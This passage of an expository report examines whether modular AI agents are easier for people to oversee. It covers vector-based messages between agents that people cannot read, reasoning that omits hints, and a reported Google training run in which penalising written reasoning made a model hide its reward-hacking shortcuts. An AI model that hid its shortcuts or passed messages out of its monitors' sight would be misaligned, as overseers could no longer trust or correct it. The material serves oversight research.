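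The two models also seemed to use the concepts in similar ways. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs that each model's second stage weighted most. On average, the lists shared 4.3 entries, compared with 4.5 for two leak-free models that differed only in their random starting points. Without the extra loss, the overlap was 2.0.

This comparison shows less than it appears to. Hundreds of small weights on unnamed numbers can together outweigh five large ones, and the accuracy gap of almost 26 points shows that many predictions depend on the unnamed numbers. The gap also depends on removing 90 of the 112 concepts, since the full list describes every species completely.

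The two sides agree on much of the evidence. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that some leaky models barely respond to corrections, and found several that responded properly only once they were trained with the extra loss. They disagree about whether a good response to correction is enough. Espinosa Zarlenga judges models by their accuracy and their response to correction, and thinks nobody can test the claim that leakage makes a model less interpretable until its supporters define interpretability. Parisini and colleagues reply in effect that a model can respond well to correction and still be leaky, although a poor response does prove leakage.

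The evidence comes from concept embedding models, which represent each concept with two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent". Espinosa Zarlenga cites these models as both leaky and correctable. Correcting a concept selects the vector for its true value. On two of five datasets, including the bird photographs, that vector gave the second stage more information about the answer than the other vector did. A correction can therefore improve accuracy partly because it selects a more informative vector, regardless of what the concept means.

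An owner who wants to correct misread tickets can tolerate an unnamed number that corrections don't change, but an owner who has to show that the model doesn't favour one rail operator can't, because the number could encode that preference. If the second stage is as simple as a weighted sum, the designer could at least display how much the unnamed number contributed to each decision, so the owner would know when the named concepts had not determined it.

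### Agents that exchange vectors instead of text

Designers of language-model agents can narrow an interface the way hard concepts do. A planner's deadline field that accepts only a clock time in whole minutes has 1,440 possible values, so it can carry at most about 10 bits. The planner could still signal by writing 11:59 instead of 12:00, but not by choosing between "noon" and "midday". Free text can carry far more information. Some researchers now want to widen the interface further by having agents exchange internal vectors instead of text.

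At each step, a language model's last layer produces a vector, called a hidden state, that determines the probabilities of the next token. When the model writes, it picks one token and discards the other information in those probabilities, such as a close second choice. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Interlat, a system in which one agent writes a plan and a program saves the hidden state behind each token. A small trained network adjusts these vectors, and the program inserts them into a second agent's input, where the vectors for words would normally go.

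The second agent has to learn to read them. Its training rewards correct actions, and also rewards it for behaving differently when the message comes from another task, so that it can't simply ignore the message. On the simulated household tasks of ALFWorld, agents built on the model Qwen2.5-7B succeeded at these rates:

| Message to the acting agent | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 70.5% | 65.4% |
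| The same plan as text | 64.3% | 62.4% |
| Hidden states from a different task | 61.4% | 61.9% |
| None | 62.1% | 62.2% |

Swapping in another task's message removed the whole benefit, so the acting agent does use the contents. The advantage over text is less certain. Du and colleagues trained a separate model on written plans from the start, and it reached 67.1% and 64.9%, nearly closing the gap on new tasks. On a set of mathematics problems, training on written plans did better than hidden states overall (38.4% to 36.9%) and worse only on the hardest level (15.1% to 15.8%).

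The gain in speed is larger. Shortening the message to eight vectors cut the time to produce it from 9.19 seconds to 0.39, a factor of about 24, and a version trained to write such short messages took 0.20 seconds. That version succeeded on 66.4% of familiar tasks but only 60.5% of new ones, where it did no better than agents that received no message.

Other systems pass on a key-value cache. In a transformer, attention compares the current token with a "key" for each earlier token and copies information from the matching "values". The model stores these keys and values so it doesn't have to recompute them at every step. If one agent passes its cache to another copy of the same model, that copy can continue as if it had done the first agent's reading and reasoning itself.

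In *Selective and Hybrid-State Communication for Latent Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Smieszek and Ge (2026) tested a chain of four agents (a planner, a critic, a refiner and a judge) in which only the judge wrote text. The newer models they used also have layers that summarise earlier text in a running state, so the agents passed on that state along with the cache. Compared with a chain that exchanged text, this one generated 53% to 80% fewer output tokens and ran 1.16 to 2.78 times as fast.

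The accuracy results were mixed. With a model of nine billion parameters, the chain without text scored 97% on school mathematics, against 90% for the chain with text, but 76% against 79% on one of two programming tests. Each test had only 100 questions, so a difference of a few points could be due to chance. The choice of comparison also favours the method, because a single agent came within one point of the four-agent chain on four of the six tests and took less time on all four.

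A whole cache is large, and much of it seems unnecessary. In *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) sent the cache of only one layer, choosing the layer that kept the receiver's hidden states closest to those it had with the full cache. This cut communication volume by a factor of 28 to 36 and made the system up to three times as fast as one that sent every layer. Accuracy was comparable to that of agents exchanging text.

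*Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of 18 such systems, compares about 15 bits for a token with more than 40,000 for a hidden state, a comparison that supporters of the approach often quote. The larger figure is the storage capacity of the vector's numbers, not the amount of information the sender puts there or the receiver uses. If agents do about as well with one layer's cache as with text, most of that capacity probably goes unused. A 20-token sentence can carry up to 300 bits, which is ample for a deadline and a rule about fares.

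### What an overseer loses without text

If the planner passes vectors to the selector, the ticket assistant's owner can't check the deadline before payment, search the log for the name of a rail operator, or change 12:00 to 15:00. When a record has no readable meaning, all the information it conveys gets past the person inspecting it. Du and colleagues acknowledge that such messages make debugging, monitoring and failure analysis harder.

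With Interlat's full-length messages, the sender still writes a plan in words, and the owner could keep a copy. But the acting agent receives the vectors behind the words, which may favour an option the plan never mentions. This is similar to the owner reading a rounded concept score while the next stage uses the decimals. With the eight-vector messages, there is no written plan to keep.

The owner can still run a crude intervention test by swapping whole messages, as Du and colleagues did. This shows whether the message matters, but not which part of it set the deadline. If the owner swaps in vectors from another traveller's request with a 15:00 deadline, those vectors might also carry that traveller's preferences. Someone with access to the model could look for interpretable features in the vectors, but the main attraction of separate modules was that an overseer could read the interface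 without such work.

Liu recommends text for final answers and for tasks that people need to oversee, and vectors for intermediate messages that users don't need to see. This division is awkward for a modular system, because the owner can see a wrong ticket in any design but needs the intermediate messages to find out which module caused it. A safer compromise would use vectors only within a module, such as between agents that share the planner's job, and require text or typed fields between modules.

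The method also needs access to a model's internal states, which companies that sell access to models over the internet generally don't provide. For now, it can be used mostly on open-weight models and by developers on their own systems.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Even when the messages are in text, they may not contain the reasons for a decision. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, but they compute each word of that reasoning, and the answer, in hidden states that can draw on the whole prompt. A banner on the booking site can make the model more likely to choose one train without making it more likely to write the word "banner". Training on correct answers doesn't change this, because it rewards the answer whether or not the written reasoning gives its cause.

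Splitting the agent into modules doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the banner sways the planner, which then writes the note "the 11:40 is the most convenient choice". The selector never sees the banner and follows the note exactly. Any test of whether later steps use the note would show that they do, but the owner still wouldn't learn why the planner preferred the 11:40. The note could also contain a deliberately hidden message.

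Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. Further training that rewarded correct answers made models mention the hint more often at first, but the improvement soon levelled off. These models date from early 2025, and newer ones may differ.

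The measure covers hints that a model could use without writing out any steps. A harder problem may be one the model can't solve without writing down intermediate results, and then the text has to contain much of what the answer depends on. An overseer can therefore trust the ticket assistant's arithmetic on a complicated fare more than its explanation for a simple preference between two trains.

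### Google's training accident

Developers can make omissions more common by training on the reasoning itself. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google did this by accident. The company was penalising a model for reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task properly. The penalty was supposed to depend only on the model's solutions, but it also depended on the written reasoning.

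During training, mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%. Someone who monitored only the text would have concluded that the penalty was working. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a further figure from Google's safety report: signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26% more common.

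A comparison run suggests that the penalty on the reasoning made the model mention its shortcuts less often. In a similar run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any released model, so the exact percentages may not apply to other models. Even at the end of the run with the penalty on reasoning, the model mentioned almost two-thirds of its shortcuts, and monitoring the text would have caught many of them.

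Models may also differ in how easily they can leave things out of their reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any current model on a benchmark of how well models control what they write there, and that nobody knew this when Google released the model because the benchmark didn't exist yet. A model with more control over its reasoning can presumably adapt it more easily to a penalty.

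The same thing could happen to the records of a modular agent. If the ticket assistant's owner searches the planner's notes for "prefer this operator" and retrains the planner to avoid such notes, the retraining could remove the preference or only stop the planner from writing it down. The notes would look the same in both cases. Google gives the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The owner could follow the same policy by scoring only the tickets the assistant buys and using the notes to find out what went wrong.

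## Can an overseer who reads the parts find and fix errors in the whole?

Even if each module does its job, later steps use its output, and the record includes everything important, the system can still produce a bad result. An overseer then has to find which part caused it and change that part without breaking something else. Investigators did much of this after a fatal self-driving car crash in 2018, because the car had recorded what its separate modules were doing.

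### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its final report on the crash in 2019. One part of the car's software detected objects and classified them as vehicles, bicycles, pedestrians or "other". Another predicted each object's path from its class and its earlier positions, and the car planned its movements around those predictions.

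The sensors first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The car's data show what happened next:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
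| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its way |

Each time the class changed, the path predictor discarded the object's earlier positions. Without them, it usually treated the woman as stationary. When the class briefly stayed the same, the predictor used her recent positions, but it also assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. Until 1.2 seconds before impact, it did not predict that she would enter the car's path. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the system never classified her as a pedestrian and was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

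By then the car was travelling at 43 mph, or about 19 metres per second. At the software's braking limit of 7 metres per second squared, it needed about 27 metres to stop and had about 23. The software then delayed braking for one second, which Uber had designed it to do in emergencies so that it wouldn't brake hard for false alarms. The design relied on the operator to take over, but the software gave no alert when the second began. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, had been looking down until about a second before impact.

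Investigators could tell from the records that the software had detected the woman, and they could identify the rule that made it discard her earlier positions. Uber changed the predictor to keep an object's history when its class changes, and removed the one-second delay. It then ran the sensor data from the crash through a later version of the software, which recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking in time to avoid her. That version had other improvements too, so the simulation doesn't show how much the new prediction rule would have achieved by itself.

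None of these records prevented the crash. The classes changed faster than anyone in the car could have read them, and the system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. Uber also filmed its operators, but the NTSB found that the company rarely used the footage to check whether they were paying attention.

If Uber had used an end-to-end network, investigators could still have examined the camera images and the steering and braking commands. But they would have had no list of classes and predicted paths, and would have needed to reconstruct something like it from the network's internals. The Tempe crash is good evidence that module records help people explain a failure, though one crash can't show how often they do.

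### Errors in the handover between modules

Two behaviours, each reasonable on its own, together repeatedly erased the evidence that something was moving across the road. The predictor discarded the woman's earlier positions when the classifier changed her label, which might make sense because bicycles and parked cars move differently. The classifier, in turn, revised its first label, as can be expected with a distant object at night.

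The car had lost another safeguard because of a conflict between parts. Volvo had fitted its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise competing commands. Uber resolved both problems after the crash and kept Volvo's system on.

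A ticket assistant could fail in a similar way without any false statement in its records. Suppose the planner correctly writes "arrive before 12:00", meaning local time in Lyon, and the timetable module correctly lists a summer train as arriving at 10:40 Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which is 12:40 in Lyon. The selector compares the two numbers without converting them and books a train that arrives too late. An owner who checked each module's output against its label would approve all three. The error arises because the timetable module gives times in UTC and the selector treats them as local, much as the effect of a rule in XCON could depend on other rules.

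A typed interface that required a time zone would prevent this mistake. But designers can add such a field only if they anticipate the mismatch, and nobody had given the Tempe predictor a way to receive the information that a reclassified object was still the same object.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Software agents leave much longer records than a six-second crash does. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether anyone can find the cause of a failure in such records. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together. Three specialists identified the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, the earliest step where a correct action would have turned failure into success.

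Suppose the ticket assistant's planner writes the deadline as 15:00 instead of 12:00 at step 2, the selector chooses the 14:20 at step 4, and the assistant pays at step 5. Either writing the right deadline at step 2 or choosing the 11:40 at step 4 would have prevented the wrong booking. Step 2 is the decisive step because it comes first.

The specialists spent about 84 hours in total on the labels, and each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their own. Zhang and colleagues then had language models look for the mistake in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading it one step at a time, or repeatedly choosing which half contained the mistake. At best, the models identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the mistaken step 14.2% of the time.

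Those logs contained what each agent wrote but not what it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that this makes at least 21% of the Who&When failures impossible to diagnose reliably. In the time-zone example, a log of outputs would show that the selector chose the wrong train, but not that it had received a misleading number from the timetable. The same researchers' new collection, TraceElephant, covers 220 failures from three systems and records every input and output, along with each component's instructions and the system's design.

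A language model that could search these records did considerably better with the full version:

| Evidence available | Correct component | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full records, but not the right answer to the task | 59.1% | 26.1% |
| Full records and the ability to rerun steps | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The first, second and fourth rows are for an investigator who knows the correct answer to the task. An owner often won't know it, so the third row is more realistic for everyday oversight. The results come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and current models may do better.

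Full records nearly doubled the model's accuracy at identifying the step that caused a failure, so designers who want a debuggable agent should log what each module receives as well as what it produces. Even with full records, the model chose the wrong step in about seven failures out of ten.

To test a suspected mistake, the investigating program replays the task up to that point, changes the input to steer the component away from the mistake, and checks the next three steps. Chen and colleagues limited the test to three steps partly because many failures came from flaws in a system's overall design, so correcting one step might not make the whole task succeed. The test can therefore support a diagnosis without showing that correcting the mistake would have been enough for the task to succeed.

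Early mistakes were especially hard to find in Magentic-One, a hand-built system in which a central "orchestrator" directs specialised agents. The model found the decisive step in 52% of failures that began in the last third of a run, but in only 8% of those that began in the first third. Most failures began early, often with a poor plan or a task sent to the wrong agent. Such a choice can look reasonable until much later, when other agents have built on it and perhaps made the error worse. An overseer would most like to catch these mistakes because so much of the later work depends on them.

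The third system in the collection, SWE-Agent, uses a single agent to repair software. Accuracy was similar to that for the two systems with several agents:

| System | Failures | Correct component | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain-Agent (assembles a team for each task) | 85 | 67.1% | 30.6% |
| Magentic-One (fixed team) | 91 | 67.0% | 30.8% |
| SWE-Agent (single agent) | 44 | 63.6% | 29.6% |

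This comparison doesn't show that modules make no difference, because SWE-Agent is modular too. It has separate components for planning, coordination and tool use, and the investigating model had to choose which one was at fault. An end-to-end network has no such components, so the test couldn't be run on one in this form. SWE-Agent also worked on different tasks, and its gap of about three points amounts to one or two failures out of 44. The results suggest only that dividing work among more agents made little difference to diagnosing failures.

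### Unclear responsibility

Specialists don't always agree on the cause either. Three experts labelled TraceElephant for Chen and colleagues. Before they discussed their answers, their agreement score was 0.72 for the component responsible and 0.64 for the decisive step, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is fairly good, but they had experience building such systems and worked from the complete record with a shared definition of the decisive step.

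The definition used can change which module is held responsible. Suppose the ticket assistant's planner sets the wrong deadline, and a checker that should compare it with the traveller's message approves it. Under the Who&When rule, the planner is responsible because its mistake came first. Under the TraceElephant rule, the checker is responsible because the booking could still have been saved until it approved the deadline. The owner could reasonably repair either module. But if the planner's designers rely on the checker, and the checker's designers assume the planner is usually right, each team may leave the repair to the other.

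Agreement falls further when experts have more freedom. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to go through 289 records and mark every step they thought had caused a failure. The experts differed in up to about 60% of cases, often because they disagreed about how the agents should have approached the task. For example, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept it starting with code.

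In and colleagues argue that language models have scored badly on this task largely because the tests accept only one answer. When they asked models the same question several times, the answers covered many of the causes that experts had named. The low scores on Who&When and TraceElephant may therefore understate what models can do. But an owner with four plausible causes still has to find out which repair works, and some of those causes may be plans or memories that the agent never used.

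### When a correction makes the answer worse

An overseer who has found a real mistake can still do harm by correcting it. The concept model from earlier shows how. It predicts whether a traveller will accept an offer, using the sum

s = −5 + 4 × (before noon) + 2 × (direct) + 1 × (refundable).

Suppose the traveller would refuse a non-refundable ticket for a train that arrives before noon but isn't direct. The network gets two concepts wrong, reading the train as late and direct:

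| Concepts corrected | s | Predicted chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| None | −5 + 2 = −3 | 5% |
| Arrival time only | −5 + 4 + 2 = 1 | 73% |
| Arrival time and direct service | −5 + 4 = −1 | 27% |

The two mistakes had offset each other, so when the owner corrects only the arrival time, a right prediction becomes wrong. It becomes right again only after the second correction. Both corrections are true, and no information has leaked through the scores.

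Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, studied how often partial corrections do harm. They used models that pass on unnamed numbers beside the named concepts. For a set of corrected concepts S, they define

harm(S) = average loss after correcting S − average loss with no corrections.

A positive value means the corrections made predictions worse overall. This is a practical concern because a model may have hundreds of concepts, and a busy overseer will check only a few.

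Unnamed numbers add a second way for corrections to fail. Suppose the network often misreads one operator's refundable tickets as non-refundable. During training, the second stage might learn to compensate by raising the chance of acceptance whenever an unnamed number indicates that operator. If the owner then corrects "refundable" but the unnamed number stays the same, the model in effect counts the refund twice. Verghese and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, proved that the harm from such corrections can be arbitrarily large however close a model comes to meeting Espinosa Zarlenga's two conditions for benign leakage.

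They then trained models to identify 200 species of bird, using 80 lists of 50 concepts, and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. In ordinary models, correcting all 50 concepts increased the average loss by 0.0198. With Espinosa Zarlenga's extra loss term in training, it reduced the average loss by 0.0019. But in 91.2% of the correction orders, predictions were still worse at some point than with no corrections.

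To address this, Verghese and colleagues added a penalty for each correction that makes things worse:

penalty = max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it).

With both kinds of training, the share of orders that passed through a harmful point fell to 51.4%, and accuracy stayed at about 78%. The 91.2% figure sounds worse than it is because it counts any increase in loss, however small. The largest increase along the way averaged 0.0054 without the new penalty and 0.0004 with it. But these are averages over many pictures, and a correction that helps on average can still spoil the prediction for a particular picture.

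Corrections did more harm when the concept list left out more of what determined the answer. They are therefore safest when the list is nearly complete, the overseer can check all the related concepts together, and the developer has trained the model to respond well to partial corrections. An owner who changes one line and reruns the assistant should check that the new booking is better.

### People reading plans and logs

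The overseer in these examples reads every relevant line and understands it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, reports three studies of what people actually do with an agent's records. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. They used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web, shows its plan, describes each action and keeps screenshots.

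In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them found the right answer. The estimate was in the agent's records, but participants found these long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final result.

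In the second study, participants judged finished tasks with the help of one of three short summaries, and they often missed errors. They recognised only 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because each summary came with different tasks. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. They treated a sensible plan as evidence that the agent had carried out each step correctly, although it is weak evidence of that.

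The third study tested a new display that linked requirements and assumptions to the relevant parts of the record. Participants who found an error took 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 with the ordinary display. Overall accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues don't consider the difference meaningful. The reported averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the whole gain came from two fewer false alarms. When people missed an error, their confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale with the new display, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary one.

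In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) let 248 people edit an agent's plan before it acted and then supervise each step. The six everyday tasks included booking flights and paying by credit card. Participants' involvement helped when they fixed a poor plan or an error in execution, but it didn't teach them when to trust the agent. Plausible plans misled them, and some of their edits made plans worse. The agents used GPT-3.5, which makes more mistakes than current models, but a stronger model's wrong plans may be even more plausible.

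People notice errors much more reliably when the failure is visible. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it failed visibly, and sometimes it had a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others produced evidence of the defect and misread it. A rule that stops the ticket assistant's purchase when the arrival time is later than the traveller's deadline could therefore protect the owner better than a more detailed log.

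A language model could also read the records and point out what a person should check. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested eight models as monitors of software agents. In one test, the monitors read 100 real coding sessions, each cut off just before the user objected to something, and had to identify the decision that needed the user's attention. No model scored above 0.52 out of 1. A program that grouped each request with the agent's actions and replies improved the scores of seven of the eight models, mostly by modest amounts. Such a monitor can shorten an overseer's reading, but an overseer who stops reading the full log will find it harder to notice the decisions the monitor misses.

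People can still add a kind of check that agents lack. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three scientific experiments in which a person worked with a lead agent and several other AI agents. Between 59% and 68% of corrections involved at least two participants in making, noticing or fixing the error. The person caught 8% to 18% of all the corrected errors that someone else had made, but made only one fix. The agents tended to find faults by reading code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense.

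Reading also gets harder as tasks grow. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) studied how 17 software developers supervise their agents and found that they mostly delegated fairly small tasks, which made the work easier to review afterwards. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs can't reliably catch agents' errors and that people need to supervise agents while they run. That would let an overseer intervene before a payment goes through, but it requires the sustained attention that the operator in Tempe failed to give.

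## What explicit modules cost in capability

A module that writes a readable record usually passes on less information than it received. The ticket assistant's planner turns a whole message into a few constraints, and if the selector receives only those, it can't recover anything the planner left out. Writing and reading records also takes computation. But structure sometimes improves results, as when a program enforces a plan that an agent would otherwise abandon. Measuring the net effect requires experiments that give the same amount of computation to designs with and without explicit modules.

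### How a message loses information

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a short proof that dividing a system can't add information. Let C be everything a single agent would have in front of it, including the request, the web pages and its own reasoning so far. Let M be the messages that a divided system passes on, and Y the correct answer. The mutual information between Y and C is the number of bits by which knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y:

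I(Y; C) = H(Y) − H(Y | C).

The divided system writes M from C, perhaps with some randomness. Someone who already has C therefore learns nothing more about Y from M, so I(Y; M | C) = 0. The total information in C and M is the same whichever of them comes first:

I(Y; C) + I(Y; M | C) = I(Y; M) + I(Y; C | M).

The second term on the left is zero, and the last term can't be negative, so

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M).

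This result is the data processing inequality. The information lost is I(Y; C | M), which is what C still reveals about the answer Y to someone who has read M. Tran and Kiela show that the lowest achievable error rate with C is likewise no higher than with M. This holds because an agent with C could always write M itself and then do what the receiver of M would have done.

Suppose two trains reach Lyon in time, the 10:55 for €62 and the 11:40 for €48, and only the 10:55 carries bicycles. Half of all travellers mention a bicycle in their message. The planner's record has fields for destination, date, deadline and fare, but none for bicycles:

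| | Selector reads the message | Selector reads only the record |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining uncertainty about the right train | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Information about the right train | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Lowest possible error rate | 0% | 50% |

If only one traveller in ten had a bicycle, a selector that always chose the 11:40 would score 90% on average, even though it would be wrong for every traveller with a bicycle.

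The designer could add a bicycle field, but would have to anticipate the need for one. A free-text note would let the planner include unexpected details, but would be harder for software to check. Letting the selector read the original message would remove the loss completely, but information could then reach the selector without appearing in the record.

Losses can also build up over several handovers. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) models a yes-or-no decision by its bias, which is 2 × accuracy − 1. Each message multiplies the bias by a reliability γ between 0 and 1. If a module is right 90% of the time, its bias is 0.8. If the receiver misreads one message in 20, γ is 0.9, and three handovers reduce the bias to 0.8 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.58 and the accuracy to about 79%. This assumes that the later modules only relay the decision. A module that checked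 it against other evidence could raise the accuracy again.

### When a single agent reads badly

The proof assumes that the single agent makes full use of C, but language models often overlook relevant details in long or cluttered contexts. Let C̃ be the part of C that the model effectively uses. By the inequality, M still contains no more information than C, but it may contain more than C̃. In the ticket assistant example, a single model that has to read 40 pages of timetables and reviews along with the request might miss the bicycle. A planner that reads only the request would be more likely to note it.

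Tran and Kiela tested this exception by corrupting the context given to Qwen3-30B for questions that require linking several facts. They compared a single agent with a "Sequential" design, in which a planner divides the question into steps, each step passes its text to the next, and a final call writes the answer. The single agent did better when they replaced 30% of the context's tokens with random ones. The two designs were closer at 50%, and Sequential was clearly ahead at 70%. Masking tokens instead of replacing them produced a similar but weaker reversal.

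Adding irrelevant sentences on similar topics narrowed the gap but didn't reverse the order. This test is the most like a cluttered web page, because booking sites rarely contain randomly replaced words. The exception is real, but the experiment gives little reason to expect it just because a context is long.

### Equal budgets for reasoning

In their main experiments, Tran and Kiela gave one agent and several multi-agent designs the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model generates while reasoning, excluding the prompt and the final answer. They used four models and two sets of questions, FRAMES and the four-step questions in MuSiQue. Besides Sequential, they tested designs such as debate, in which two agents answer independently and then criticise each other. Average accuracy was:

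| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

The first row is uninformative because 100 tokens left no design enough room for useful reasoning. From 1,000 tokens upward, Sequential scored three to four percentage points below the single agent, while debate nearly matched the single agent at the largest budgets. Sequential's deficit is more relevant here because its design most resembles a system of modules that pass readable records forward.

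Dividing the work into written steps broadened the search but made the system less likely to use what it had found. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single agent correctly answered 124 MuSiQue questions that Sequential got wrong, while the reverse happened on 72. Sequential considered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent on the 72 questions that only it got right. On the 124 it got wrong, it tended to drift away from the question, and in 23 of them the right answer appeared in its reasoning but not in its final answer.

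The designs didn't always reach their token limits. On these questions, Gemini used roughly half as many tokens alone as in the Sequential design, so extra computation doesn't explain the single agent's lead. However, the experiments covered text questions without tools, whereas an agent that buys tickets or repairs software has to gather much of its evidence as it goes.

### Tasks that require tools

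*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), from researchers at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied such tasks. Its latest version compares a single agent with four multi-agent designs across 260 configurations, using six benchmarks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the independent design, agents work separately and a program joins their outputs. In the centralised design, an orchestrator assigns work and checks the results. In the decentralised design, agents debate with each other. The hybrid design combines an orchestrator with discussion between agents.

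The last two columns give the change in success relative to the single agent:

| Benchmark | Single agent's success | Best multi-agent design | Worst multi-agent design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
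| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The centralised design raised success on financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%, while independent agents lowered success on PlanCraft from 56.8% to 17.0%. Despite these large differences, the average change across all benchmarks and designs was −0.3%.

Kim and colleagues compared records from the two extremes. On a financial question, one agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. Each brought back evidence that the others didn't have. In PlanCraft, a single agent took three turns to look up the recipe for a wall, move the stone into place and craft the wall. The centralised system assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting.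 The first two jobs were redundant, because looking up a recipe takes one step and every agent can already see the inventory.

Dividing the work by subject helped, with each agent doing its own reading and reasoning, but dividing it more by function hurt, with separate agents for looking things up, keeping track of the situation and acting. One example can't establish a general rule, but this is some evidence against building a separate module for each mental function.

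### The 45% threshold and the spread of errors

Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results and estimated that adding agents starts to reduce performance once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of a task's cases. A strong agent leaves few failures for its partners to fix, while the coordination overhead stays the same. The threshold correctly predicted whether extra agents would help in 15 of 16 pairings of an AI model with either SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench.

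The 45% threshold is still only a tendency. On WorkBench the single agent scored well above 45%, but decentralised agents did slightly better. On Terminal-Bench the single agent scored below 45%, but the centralised design did much worse. Kim and colleagues also downgraded the term behind the threshold from a confirmed effect to a "directional" pattern once they accounted for results from the same benchmark being related. The threshold applies to a model on a given task, so better models don't make teams of agents obsolete if people also give those models harder work.

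The statistical model's predictive fit was modest. It explained about 37% of the variation in results it hadn't been fitted to, or 41% with a measure of capability based on agent tasks. A simpler version that used only the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36%, so the detailed measures of coordination added very little. The full model was better at choosing between designs, and picked the best one for 87% of held-out configurations. Predicting success rates on an unfamiliar benchmark was much harder.

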